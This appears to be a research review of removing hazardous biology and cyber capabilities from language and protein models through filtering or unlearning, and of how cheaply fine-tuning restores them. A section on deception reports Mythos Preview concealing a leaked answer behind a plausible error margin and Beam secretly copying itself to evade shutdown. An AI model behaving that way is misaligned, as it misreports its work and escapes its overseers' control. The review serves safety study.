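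Rathi and Radford report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" for the largest model trained with placeholders. The filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. This describes the model before anyone tries to restore the capability, not how much training it takes to restore it. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. Both figures look much more extreme than GRAM's compute ratios, partly because Rathi and Radford removed the non-medical words from their test articles, while Roland and colleagues scored every word of a virology paper, including the ordinary English.

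The recovery results are more modest. The researchers counted how many tokens of medical text each 1.8-billion-parameter model needed to match an ordinary one. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many as models that had undergone unlearning. Models trained with token filtering needed 3 times as many if they had seen the medical words, and 13 times as many if placeholders had hidden them.

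Larger models are better protected when measured by the slowdown, which grew with model size, in line with the trend that Roland and colleagues found. But they are worse protected when measured by the share of the original training computing needed for recovery, which fell as models grew, whichever method the researchers had used. The share fell fastest for unlearning, so filtering's advantage over unlearning widened. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite trend in protein models, where larger models needed a larger share.

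Roland and colleagues also report that removal became harder to undo as their models grew. But their test favours that conclusion because they used the same half a million tokens at every size, while the training data grew with the model. The sample was about a fifth of the text an ordinary model sees on the subject for the smallest model, and about 0.2% for the largest. A real attacker could collect more text for a larger model.

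None of these trends extends to frontier models. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective again at some model size, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents the filter misses or from examples in the prompt.

### Why unlearning fails sooner

Unlearning mostly suppresses what a model has already learned. Both Shilov et al. and Rathi and Radford used RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which trains the model to turn hazardous text into meaningless internal signals. The later layers can't use these signals, so the model appears to lack the capability, but fine-tuning only has to undo the misdirection to restore it.

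The pace of the recovery fits this explanation. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the unlearned models started much worse at medical text than the filtered ones, then improved sharply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. The filtered models improved gradually, as expected of models learning the material for the first time.

The best evidence that a removed ability is still in the model comes from fine-tuning on unrelated text. A model can't learn virology from text that contains none, so if the ability returns, it must have been there already. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities hidden by RMU, an unlearning method. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) likewise reports that unlearned models tend to regain forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data that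 doesn't include it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested both kinds of defence by fine-tuning their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazard scores did not change. Even an honest user, such as a hospital fine-tuning an unlearned model on its own records, could bring back the hazardous ability without meaning to, and might never notice.

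Suppression may work better if the developer applies it before the model learns the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added false biology documents to the last stage of training and found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success with a cruder method, which filtered medical documents out of the training data and periodically adjusted the model during pretraining to make it worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

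They then fine-tuned their models on medical journal articles until each one matched an ordinary model's loss on such articles. At 1 billion parameters, this took 2.09 million tokens for the model with this added suppression, 0.10 million for filtering alone, 0.15 million for filtering followed by RMU, and 0.23 million for token filtering. The added suppression required 3 times as many tokens as filtering alone in their smallest model and 20 times as many in the largest, with little loss of general ability. If this trend continues at larger sizes, a developer could combine the suppression with filtering, though 2 million tokens is still a small amount of text.

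### What "resists fine-tuning" means in each study

All of these researchers report that removing a subject during pretraining makes a model resist fine-tuning, but they tested different things.

| Study | Largest model | Limit on the attempt | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens, in two passes | Correct answers to hazard questions |
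| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens, in up to 200 passes | Lowest loss the model reached |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Until recovery | Tokens needed to match an ordinary model's loss |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Until recovery | Tokens needed to match an ordinary model's loss |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Until recovery | Tokens needed to match an ordinary model's loss |

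A model could do well in Roland and colleagues' test and still regain the removed capability in a training run as long as O'Brien and colleagues'. The claim that SGTM takes seven times as many steps to undo as unlearning only compares the two methods. It doesn't show whether either is good enough, since seven times a very small number of steps can still be a small number.

Even researchers who used the same measure got very different results. Shilov and colleagues needed at least 85 million tokens for a filtered model to match an ordinary one, while Glarou and Jaggi needed 0.10 million for a model four times the size. The results probably differ because of the text used for testing. Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia articles about biology, and their ordinary model had already trained on many of those, so a filtered model had to learn the same material to match it. Glarou and Jaggi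 tested on journal articles, but their ordinary model had learned medicine from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up largely by learning how journal articles are written.

A novel's worth of text can't contain a medical education, so a filtered model that catches up on text prediction after 100,000 tokens has probably not learned much medicine. For someone deciding whether to publish a model, a low figure on text prediction is therefore less alarming than it looks, and a high figure isn't enough to base the decision on without a test of what the model can answer or do. O'Brien and colleagues' questions come closer to such a test, but they measure factual recall, and someone planning an attack would also need practical help.

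### Computing, data and skill

These studies measured only one of the three parts of recovery cost well, the computing, and it is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues' $50 figure is for a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and they put the cost of restoring their largest protein model at under $80. The computing per token rises roughly in proportion to a model's size, so if a model with 100 billion parameters needed the same 305 million tokens, the run would still cost less than $1,000. Larger models may need more text, but the price would have to rise a great deal to stop a determined group.

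The cost of data is much less certain. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text may become the main obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests, including the text they used for fine-tuning, cost more than $200,000 to make. They suggest that a comparable collection could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. That estimate may be too high for subjects that scientists discuss openly, because much of what a filter removes is still available in journals. The $200,000 also paid for expert-written test questions, which an attacker doesn't need.

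The estimate of how much training is needed may be too low for knowledge that nobody has written down or that governments keep secret. None of these studies measured how hard it is to assemble a collection of relevant text, or how much a poor collection would slow recovery. Roland and colleagues came closest by restricting the amount of text, but they drew their sample from the same collection as the withheld papers, so it was as relevant as any text an attacker could hope to find. Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding data out of their estimates.

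The developer can restore a removed capability more easily than an outsider because it still has the documents it filtered out. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could train a private copy of a filtered model on these documents fairly efficiently, while restoring the capability would still be expensive for an outsider.

None of the researchers measured how much skill it takes to restore a capability, and all of them are specialists. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, searched for the settings that restored each model fastest. That was the right way to test a defence, but it gives little indication of how a beginner would do. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. If so, the need for skill keeps out people who can't fine-tune a model at all, but a defence that lasts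 10,000 steps keeps out few others unless they lack the data.

Only one person has to restore a removed capability, because that person can upload the resulting model for everyone else to download. People already share models whose refusals they have removed. If recovery takes $50 of computing and a hard-to-find dataset, those requirements are therefore a real barrier only to the first person, unless hosting sites find the restored copy and take it down.

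## Which hazards can be separated from general ability?

Most experiments so far have removed a subject, such as medicine or Spanish, that a classifier can recognise by its vocabulary. But the hazards people fear from a released model are actions, such as growing a pathogen or breaking into a network. Removing a subject prevents an action only if the model needs knowledge of that subject to perform it and can't get that knowledge another way.

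In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines, which had recently released two open-weight models under the name Inkling, published a hypothesis about hazardous biology. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes that much of it depends on specific findings (protocols, conditions, reagents and results), which a model learns from particular documents and does not infer. If so, a developer could separate this hazard from general intelligence by leaving those documents out of the training data. The hypothesis contradicts the common assumption that dangerous capabilities appear without specific training as models become more intelligent.

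The company calls this an open research question and gives two reasons for doubt. A capable model might use reasoning to reconstruct what the developer filtered out, and the distinction between dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge might be too unclear to filter by. The company based its justification for releasing Inkling on safety tests, not on this hypothesis.

How far the hypothesis holds for a given hazard depends on whether the model learns the hazardous ability from documents that a developer can identify, whether useful work needs the same ability, and whether the model can look up or work out the missing part while it runs.

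### Specific laboratory knowledge

The hypothesis is most plausible for laboratory details. For example, somebody measured how long a certain kind of cell takes to recover after thawing and wrote it down. A model can't deduce that figure from the principles of biology, though it may be able to suggest a sensible range for a skilled user to try.

Models learn a lot of practical virology when nobody removes it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, for which the company postponed filters for specific harms. Beam scored 52% on the text questions of a virology test that covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting but excludes explicitly hazardous material. Human experts scored 21.1%.

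The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did no better than guessing on the stricter version of their test, but they were far smaller than Beam, and Reflection AI did not train a filtered version of Beam. We therefore don't know how much of Beam's score comes from having read virology papers and how much from reasoning about why an experiment might fail. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model of Beam's size would test the hypothesis much better than anything available now.

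Even if the hypothesis is right and hazardous knowledge can be separated from general intelligence, some beneficial work depends on that knowledge. Roland and colleagues point out that making vaccines takes some of the same knowledge as developing biological weapons.

### Biology as a whole

A developer who is unsure which documents matter could remove a whole field, which works fairly well. In a variant of their Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues loosened the masking so that the complete model stayed good at biology. Deleting the reserved part still removed most of that ability (a "compute penalty" of 88%, compared with 95% for filtering). When Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, their models became only slightly worse at biology.

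Hazardous biology isn't a separate field, however. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and harmless scientific tasks share vocabulary, sentence patterns and reasoning, so trying to unlearn one damages the other. Removing the whole field avoids the need to find the boundary, but leaves the developer with little control within that field. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease.

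Sometimes a harmful ability is the same as a useful one, applied to the opposite goal. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a drug discovery model that listed tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours, after its users changed its objective from minimising toxicity to maximising it. The model had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them, so there was no separate harmful part to delete. Making a weapon would still take much more than a list of candidates. The review also treats designing a sequence, constructing a viable organism and giving it hazardous properties as distinct achievements.

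Some evidence suggests that a model's ability in virology doesn't simply follow from its ability in general biology. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on molecular biology and virology. Kimi K3 came first in molecular biology with 59.3% but scored 50.5% in virology. Beam came eighth in molecular biology with 48.5% but tied for third in virology. The virology test had only 107 questions, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

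Thinking Machines' concern that a model could re-derive withheld knowledge also applies more strongly here than to laboratory details. The more ordinary biology a developer keeps, the more a capable model has to reason from. Removing more would reduce that risk but make the model less useful to doctors and students.

### Finding and exploiting software flaws

A software flaw is a mistake that lets a program do something its author didn't intend. Programmers find flaws by reading the code and working out what will happen when the program receives unexpected input, as they do when debugging their own work. After finding a flaw, an attacker has to write an exploit, which uses the flaw to take control of a system or steal data.

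Offensive cyber skill is hard to remove because the data that teaches it is largely ordinary code, and a developer who removed that code would no longer have a model that can program. Looking up facts also matters less than in biology, because the code that contains the flaw is usually in front of the model, and a previously unknown flaw isn't in any training data.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the main evidence that hacking skill can grow out of general ability. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser and had written working exploits without human guidance. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The UK AI Security Institute saw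 it carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe et al., 2026) mentions a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

A model that needs no special security training may still need security documents, and Mythos Preview's pretraining data may have included plenty of them. Beam comes closer to testing this, because Reflection AI says it excluded collections of exploits, malware source code and descriptions of attackers' methods from the training data. The company then gave Beam 50 unpublished hacking challenges. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones. It also solved the second-highest number of hard ones among the models compared, although no model solved more than 6 of those 14. Beam evidently acquired a good deal of hacking skill without the most obviously offensive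 material. How much the filtering reduced that skill is unknown, because there was no unfiltered version to compare and the report doesn't give the amount of text removed.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) found a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success at hacking challenges. This is weak evidence that the two are the same skill, because better models have usually also been trained on more text, including more about security. The report also found that models consistently failed challenges that needed long planning, but two months later Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran from the same benchmark, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release).

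The best argument on the other side is that finding flaws and exploiting them may be separate skills. The research group Epoch AI treats them separately in its review of Mythos Preview. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic's rules, summarised in *Section 3*, class detecting flaws as frequently benign and developing exploits as high-risk.

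Models also differ most at the exploit stage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a joint British and American government test, published in July 2026, of what appears to have been an open-weight model. The model failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its choosing on the target, the most severe outcome, while the best closed models did so in about 20. A developer might therefore hope to withhold the ability to write exploits but keep the ability to find flaws.

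But a simpler explanation is that writing exploits is harder than finding flaws, and the tested model was weaker. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes the gap between open-weight and closed models as real but narrowing. No experiment discussed here, including the GRAM experiments, has removed exploit writing from a model that could do it and left flaw finding intact. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but Roland and colleagues didn't test whether the model also got worse at finding flaws in programs.

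### Deception and other misbehaviour

Some developers also worry that a model might misbehave unprompted, such as by deceiving its users or evading control. Rathi and Radford suggest that it could help to filter out stories about AI systems that turn against people, or documents that explain how researchers test and monitor models. They expect their results on medicine to extend to such material but haven't tested this.

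Deception may be hard to separate from general ability because it has no vocabulary of its own. Rathi and Radford think their models could recognise medical text because it contained words the models had never been trained on, whereas toxic text consists largely of words that a model has already seen in other settings. Lies also seem to consist largely of familiar words. Filtering out documents about safety tests might usefully make a model less able to recognise a test, but the model would still be able to mislead someone.

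The knowledge a model needs to deceive people can be ordinary. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a task in which Mythos Preview had obtained the correct answer through a leak. It hid this by reporting a margin of error that was "tight but not implausibly tight". To do so, it had to know how precise an honest estimate would have been, which any model that is good at statistics knows.

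Reflection AI found something similar when it tested whether Beam would evade controls. In one scenario, Beam learned that its operators would permanently shut it down before it could finish a job. It began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could finish, and it never told anyone. Its reasoning had usually acknowledged that copying itself was not allowed. Several other models never considered doing this because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. Beam's misbehaviour therefore depended partly on its better understanding of its situation, which a developer would probably not want to remove.

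A habit, such as the cheating that Ward and colleagues removed with gradient routing, may be easier to remove than the ability behind it. Removing the habit could make a released model behave better for honest users, but offers less protection against someone who wants a deceptive model, because that person can use the model's remaining abilities to train the habit back in.

### Models that search, remember and keep learning

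The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biology when the prompt contained the relevant abstract. A model with a search tool can find the abstract itself. *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on models of 4 and 7 billion parameters that had undergone unlearning. The scores below come from questions about what the models were supposed to forget.

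| Subject | Original model | After unlearning | After unlearning, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 37.9 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| Public figures | 57.7 | 44.6 | 68.6 |

On questions about public figures, the unlearned model with tools did better than the original model without tools, and nearly as well as the original with tools (74.6). Most of the answers were facts that a single search can find. Practical virology would require the model to find many sources and combine them correctly, so losing background knowledge could matter more there.

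Chen and colleagues then trained the models not to search for the forgotten material, which lowered one model's score with tools from 68.6 to 47.5. They assumed an adversary who controls the model's tools and prompts but doesn't retrain it. But people can retrain a model with open weights, and training it not to search suppresses a behavior, much like training it to refuse.

Memory adds to the problem because many agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, save notes between sessions. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) found that such memory helped agents keep their other abilities but also restored their access to what they had unlearned. Future models may also update their own weights as they work.

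One question in the discussion under Roland and colleagues' blog post on GRAM was whether the method would still be useful once models can learn continually and re-derive missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, because the developer of a closed model could monitor what users feed it and step in before it produced dangerous instructions, and because a model that has to process millions of tokens of virology before it can help needs more computing than one that already has that knowledge.

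The first reason doesn't apply to open weights, because the developer can't see what people do with their copies. The second does apply, but only once for a model that keeps what it learns. Rathi and Radford note that a model without the knowledge would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitoring systems more to detect. This point has the same weakness as the first reason, because a model on a private computer may not be monitored.

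Removing hazardous knowledge from a model should work best for laboratory results that are hard to find online, because the model can't work them out by reasoning. It should help less if the results are in a public journal, where anyone can look them up. It should also help less with skill at finding software flaws, which is hard to look up but which a model can develop from ordinary programming.

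### What removal costs legitimate users

Removing virology from a model is meant to make it less helpful with virology, and this affects every user, including vaccine researchers. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological requests, criticises existing safeguards that refuse whole categories of biology as a precaution, because this can censor beneficial science. Deleting a module is at least as broad a restriction, and users can't get around it by explaining what their work is for.

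The researcher may also get no warning of what the model lacks. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, and another AI model rated their answers far less accurate than an unfiltered model's. Some of the filtered models' answers were nonsense. Others were coherent but false, such as one that gave cancer as a possible cause of dry lips, and a hospital might notice these less easily than nonsense.

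Developers can reduce this problem by training the model to decline questions on the missing subject. This worked well with token filtering. Models trained on text with placeholders hiding the medical words declined medical questions roughly twice as often as an unfiltered model, and still answered ordinary ones. Models trained with document filtering declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. A downloader could remove these refusals but would gain little, since the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

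Network defenders would lose more, because finding flaws is much of their job. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports on a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which automated systems had to find and repair flaws without human help. The finalists found 54 of the 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 previously unknown real flaws and repaired 11 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Thinking Machines notes that the winning team had fine-tuned a model for this work. Even withholding only exploit writing would hinder penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems, because these testers have to show that a flaw can be exploited.

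A company that hosts its own models can treat defenders differently from everyone else. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. For its later general-release model Fable 5, Anthropic used classifiers that passed cybersecurity requests to the older and weaker Opus 4.8, so ordinary defenders still got some help. An open release with its cybersecurity ability withheld has no such fallback. Large organisations might get the full version from the developer, but a small hospital or volunteer software project that relies on the free download would not have that ability.

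Legitimate users could also do recovery training themselves. A virology laboratory already has the papers and the expertise to judge the results, so it may find this easier than an attacker would. But a developer can't count on recovery being easy for honest laboratories and hard for everyone else, because both start from the same published weights.

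## What happened to biological models released without virus data?

The closest precedents for releasing a model's weights with the hazardous parts withheld are Evo 2 and ESM3-open. Both are biological foundation models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Their developers removed data on many or all viruses from the training set before publishing the weights, so that the models would be of little help with dangerous viruses. Other researchers have since retrained Evo 2 on viruses, and a team working with the UK AI Security Institute has trained a third model with and without such a filter to measure its effect.

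### What a biological foundation model does

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. They write DNA in four letters, one for each kind of nucleotide. A neural network can learn to predict these strings much as a language model learns to predict English. Evo 2 is trained to predict the next nucleotide, and the ESM models are trained to fill in hidden amino acids.

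Evo 2's training data contains no explanation of what the sequences do. But natural selection has eliminated most sequences that don't work, so a network that learns to predict the remaining ones also learns some of what makes a sequence work. Biologists can then use the model to judge a mutation. If it rates the mutated sequence as much less likely than the original, the mutation is probably harmful. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code for all domains* (2025), the announcement from the non-profit that led the work, reports over 90% accuracy at separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in a gene involved in breast cancer.

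These models can also write new sequences. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a fluorescent protein that the company's model designed. The protein shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. The same two abilities could help someone design a vaccine against a human virus or find changes that make the virus more dangerous.

### What the two developers left out

Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that outside experts had warned of the risk of accidents and misuse after the previous version. The team wanted to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

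The training data still included bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria and that doctors may one day use against infections antibiotics no longer cure. Arc Institute's March 2026 *Evo 2* update reports that 16 of 285 phage designs worked in the laboratory after researchers fine-tuned the model on similar phages. The exclusion therefore still allowed useful work on phages.

The developers published nearly everything else, including the training code and data. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides. By March 2026, people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone.

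When Brixi and colleagues tested the exclusion, the model predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Its ratings of mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements, and when testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. The team also warned that further training for a specific task might get around the exclusion.

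EvolutionaryScale released ESM3-open, a smaller, filtered version of ESM3 with 1.4 billion parameters, and kept the weights of its largest ESM3 model, which has 98 billion, private. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Users can ask ESM3 for a protein by giving keywords for its function, and the company also deleted about 14% of these keywords from the open model's vocabulary because they were connected with viruses and toxins.

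EvolutionaryScale also trained an unfiltered model of the same size, using the same amount of computing. It had both models rank mutations by their effects, then scored how well the rankings matched laboratory results, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Filtering lowered the average score from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins, but only from 0.46 to 0.45 for other proteins. A simple table of common amino-acid substitutions does about as well on the viral proteins, so the filtered model had apparently learned almost nothing about those viruses. It still predicted the shapes of viral proteins nearly as well as the unfiltered model (0.56 against 0.60 on a standard accuracy score), probably because all proteins fold according to the same physics.

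These checks show that filtering weakened the models as published. They don't show how the models would hold up against fine-tuning.

Biohub, which now publishes the ESM models, has since released a larger protein model with 6 billion parameters. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* says the release followed a risk assessment, and describes guardrails that restrict the use of sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins. Those guardrails apply only on Biohub's website, where researchers with a good reason can apply for wider access.

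### An experiment with filtered and unfiltered twins

A model that does badly on viral proteins might have done badly even without a filter, because some proteins are harder to predict. To find out, researchers can train two models that differ only in whether the training data included viruses. Maiwald and colleagues did this in October 2026 at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model that preceded ESM3. At each size, they trained an unfiltered model and compared it with models trained under increasingly broad filters.

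| Removed from the training data | Share of all sequences |
|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |
| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and similar proteins from other organisms | 4.77% |

Each filter removed everything the narrower ones did. At 3 billion parameters, the researchers had the budget to train only models with the two broadest filters and an otherwise identical model on unfiltered data.

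Three tests measured how well the models could fill in hidden amino acids, rank mutations by their effects, and identify amino acids that are far apart in the chain but touch when the protein folds. Removing virus data from the training set made models of every size worse at filling in hidden amino acids in viral proteins. On non-viral proteins, the difference was too small to matter.

Filtering reduced performance more in larger models. It had no clear effect on how well models with fewer than 650 million parameters ranked viral mutations, but it lowered the correlation by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without any virus data. On non-viral mutations, it rose by 0.23 for both.

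The filtered models got better at viral proteins as they got larger, but only about a third as much as their unfiltered counterparts. The gap widened mostly because the unfiltered models improved faster. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in language models.

Filtering also affected some viruses much more than others. In the largest model trained without viruses, a single family accounted for about 77.5% of the decline in the ability to fill in amino acids. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model had become worse at ranking mutations. Rankings barely changed for two other families with a reasonable number of measurements. The unfiltered models were best at that first family, so filtering could reduce their performance most there. For some other viruses, the unfiltered model seems to have had little ability for the filter to remove.

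ESM-2 is weaker on viral proteins than several other protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues trained their versions for less than a third as long as the originals. A better or longer-trained model would probably lose more performance on viral proteins from the same filter. They trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between model sizes could be due to chance.

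Broader filters removed more ability on viral proteins, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest and caused about 1.6 times the loss of ability. It did almost no harm on other proteins, so a developer who cares only about those has little reason to choose the narrowest filter. However, the two broadest filters also remove bacteriophage sequences, which gives developers who want to support bacteriophage research a reason to choose a narrower one.

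### What it cost to undo the filter

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins and counted a model as recovered once it matched its unfiltered counterpart. The prices below combine the computing reported in the study with its rate of $4 an hour for a high-end AI chip.

| Parameters | Filling in hidden amino acids | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million or fewer | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
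| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Even the most expensive recovery took less than half a percent of the computing used to pretrain the same model. The prices are ranges because the researchers tested the models only at intervals during fine-tuning.

The first column of prices is for bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, the slowest group to recover in the 650-million-parameter model. Recovery in that model cost about $4 to $6 for officially listed pathogens and less for most other human viruses. The headline figure of under $80 is therefore a high estimate for the viruses that people worry about.

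Recovery was nearly complete. The recovered model's average score on mutation tests was no longer below its twin's, though some individual scores were. When the researchers then trained both models on laboratory measurements, the two improved together and finished within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins. The filtered model that had not been through recovery finished 0.063 behind. The recovered model had evidently regained knowledge it could build on, rather than just learning to repeat its fine-tuning sequences. Recovery made its predictions for non-viral proteins slightly worse, by less than a tenth of its gain on viral ones.

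The filtered model regained some of its lost ability even without training on viral proteins. Training it to rank mutations in permitted proteins closed 63% of the gap between its score on viral proteins and its twin's original score. The twin improved with the same training, so a gap remained, and some of the gain was probably general skill at the task rather than knowledge of viruses. But the filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless text showed no such gain. A protein model's residual capability may depend more than a language model's on what honest users do with it after release.

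These prices exclude the cost of finding data, but that cost matters much less for proteins than for text about hazardous biology, because scientists deposit most known sequences in public databases. The main remaining obstacle is lack of skill, and it may be shrinking. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, describes language models that help people remove safeguards from biological models. It concludes that filtering slows or deters adversaries but does not block them.

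### Why larger models cost more to restore

Larger models improved faster during fine-tuning, but filtering had left them further behind their unfiltered twins, which more than cancelled the advantage. Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to recover from less data, because larger models usually learn more from each example. Training a model with 3 billion parameters also takes about four times as much computing per token as training one with 650 million.

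The evidence for the first effect is good between 150 million and 650 million parameters, where the computing needed for fine-tuning rose at least ninefold. Extra computing per token explains only about half of that increase on a logarithmic scale, so the larger model must have needed at least twice as many tokens. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, the total rose three- to sixfold, and extra computing per token could explain all of that. The researchers tested the 3-billion-parameter model too rarely during fine-tuning to show whether it needed more tokens than the 650-million-parameter model.

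As a share of the original training, the amount of training needed for recovery rose with size in Maiwald and colleagues' protein models but fell in Rathi and Radford's language models. Part of the difference may come from how much pretraining the models received. Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so a larger model that needs more tokens to recover also needs a larger share. Developers of language models usually train larger models on more data, so the share can fall even if the number of tokens needed for recovery rises. Proteins may also behave differently from English, and neither study can separate the two explanations.

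Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost of recovery could plausibly become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But by a rough extrapolation, restoring a model as large as the biggest ESM3 would cost less than $3,000 if the cost rose only in proportion to size, and between $10,000 and $60,000 if it kept rising as steeply as it did between 150 million and 650 million parameters. The higher price might discourage a lone amateur, but a funded group could pay it. The researchers tested only ordinary fine-tuning and think that cheaper methods may exist.

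### Why little ability carried over between virus families

The protein models showed little ability to reconstruct what the filter had removed. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the training data of the 650-million-parameter model, it got worse mainly at those families, and training on the remaining viruses did not make up for the missing ones.

The likely reason is that a protein model is good at proteins that resemble many others in its training data, because it can learn which positions in the chain vary and which stay the same. Viruses in the same family share ancestors, so their proteins have many such similarities. Different families often share few, so a model learns little about one from examples of another. More carries over when the relevant rules apply to all proteins. For example, filtering did less damage to predictions of whether a mutation makes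 a viral protein unstable than to predictions of how it affects the virus's fitness.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found a similar pattern in Evo 2. After a little fine-tuning on some species, the model became good at predicting a closely related species left out of the fine-tuning. With more distant relatives in the same family, it improved only somewhat in one test and not measurably in another. A filter would therefore achieve little if it removed one dangerous species but left its close relatives in the data. Removing whole families is more likely to work, at least until someone fine-tunes the model on them. Maiwald and colleagues see this as encouraging for proposals to control access to pathogen data.

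### Two attempts to retrain Evo 2

Both studies of Evo 2 started from the released version with 7 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues measured how well it ranked mutations in proteins from human viruses. Before fine-tuning, its rankings had almost no correlation with laboratory results, averaging 0.034. Fine-tuning raised the average to 0.164, close to the score of the original ESM-2, whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on one high-end chip, which would cost a little over $100 at the price used above.

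They also found that the published model's internal activity already contained information about the effects of mutations, even though its ordinary predictions seemed to show none. This makes the checks that Evo 2's developers ran before release less reassuring, because those checks covered what the model predicted and generated. Developers who want to know what a model can still do after hazardous data is withheld also have to examine its internal activity.

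In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one copy of Evo 2 on genomes of harmful human viruses and a control copy on bacteriophages. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sequence better. A model that guessed evenly among the four DNA letters would score 4. On the viruses used for fine-tuning, the first copy's score fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On human viruses it had never seen, its score fell only from 3.83 to 3.55. The control copy scored 3.73 on these unseen viruses, and the difference between the two copies was not statistically significant. Most of what the first copy learned seems to have been specific to the viruses in its fine-tuning data.

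A second test gave a more worrying but still modest result. Black and colleagues tested how well the models could predict which mutations would help a virus evade the immune system, using a virus that none of them had seen in training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the released model and the control copy did no better than chance, while the copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59. A tool built for this task scored 0.8, so someone who wanted such predictions would do better to use that tool than to retrain Evo 2. The researchers had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could process at once, which may have lowered its scores. They left some details of their method out of the paper because of the risk of misuse.

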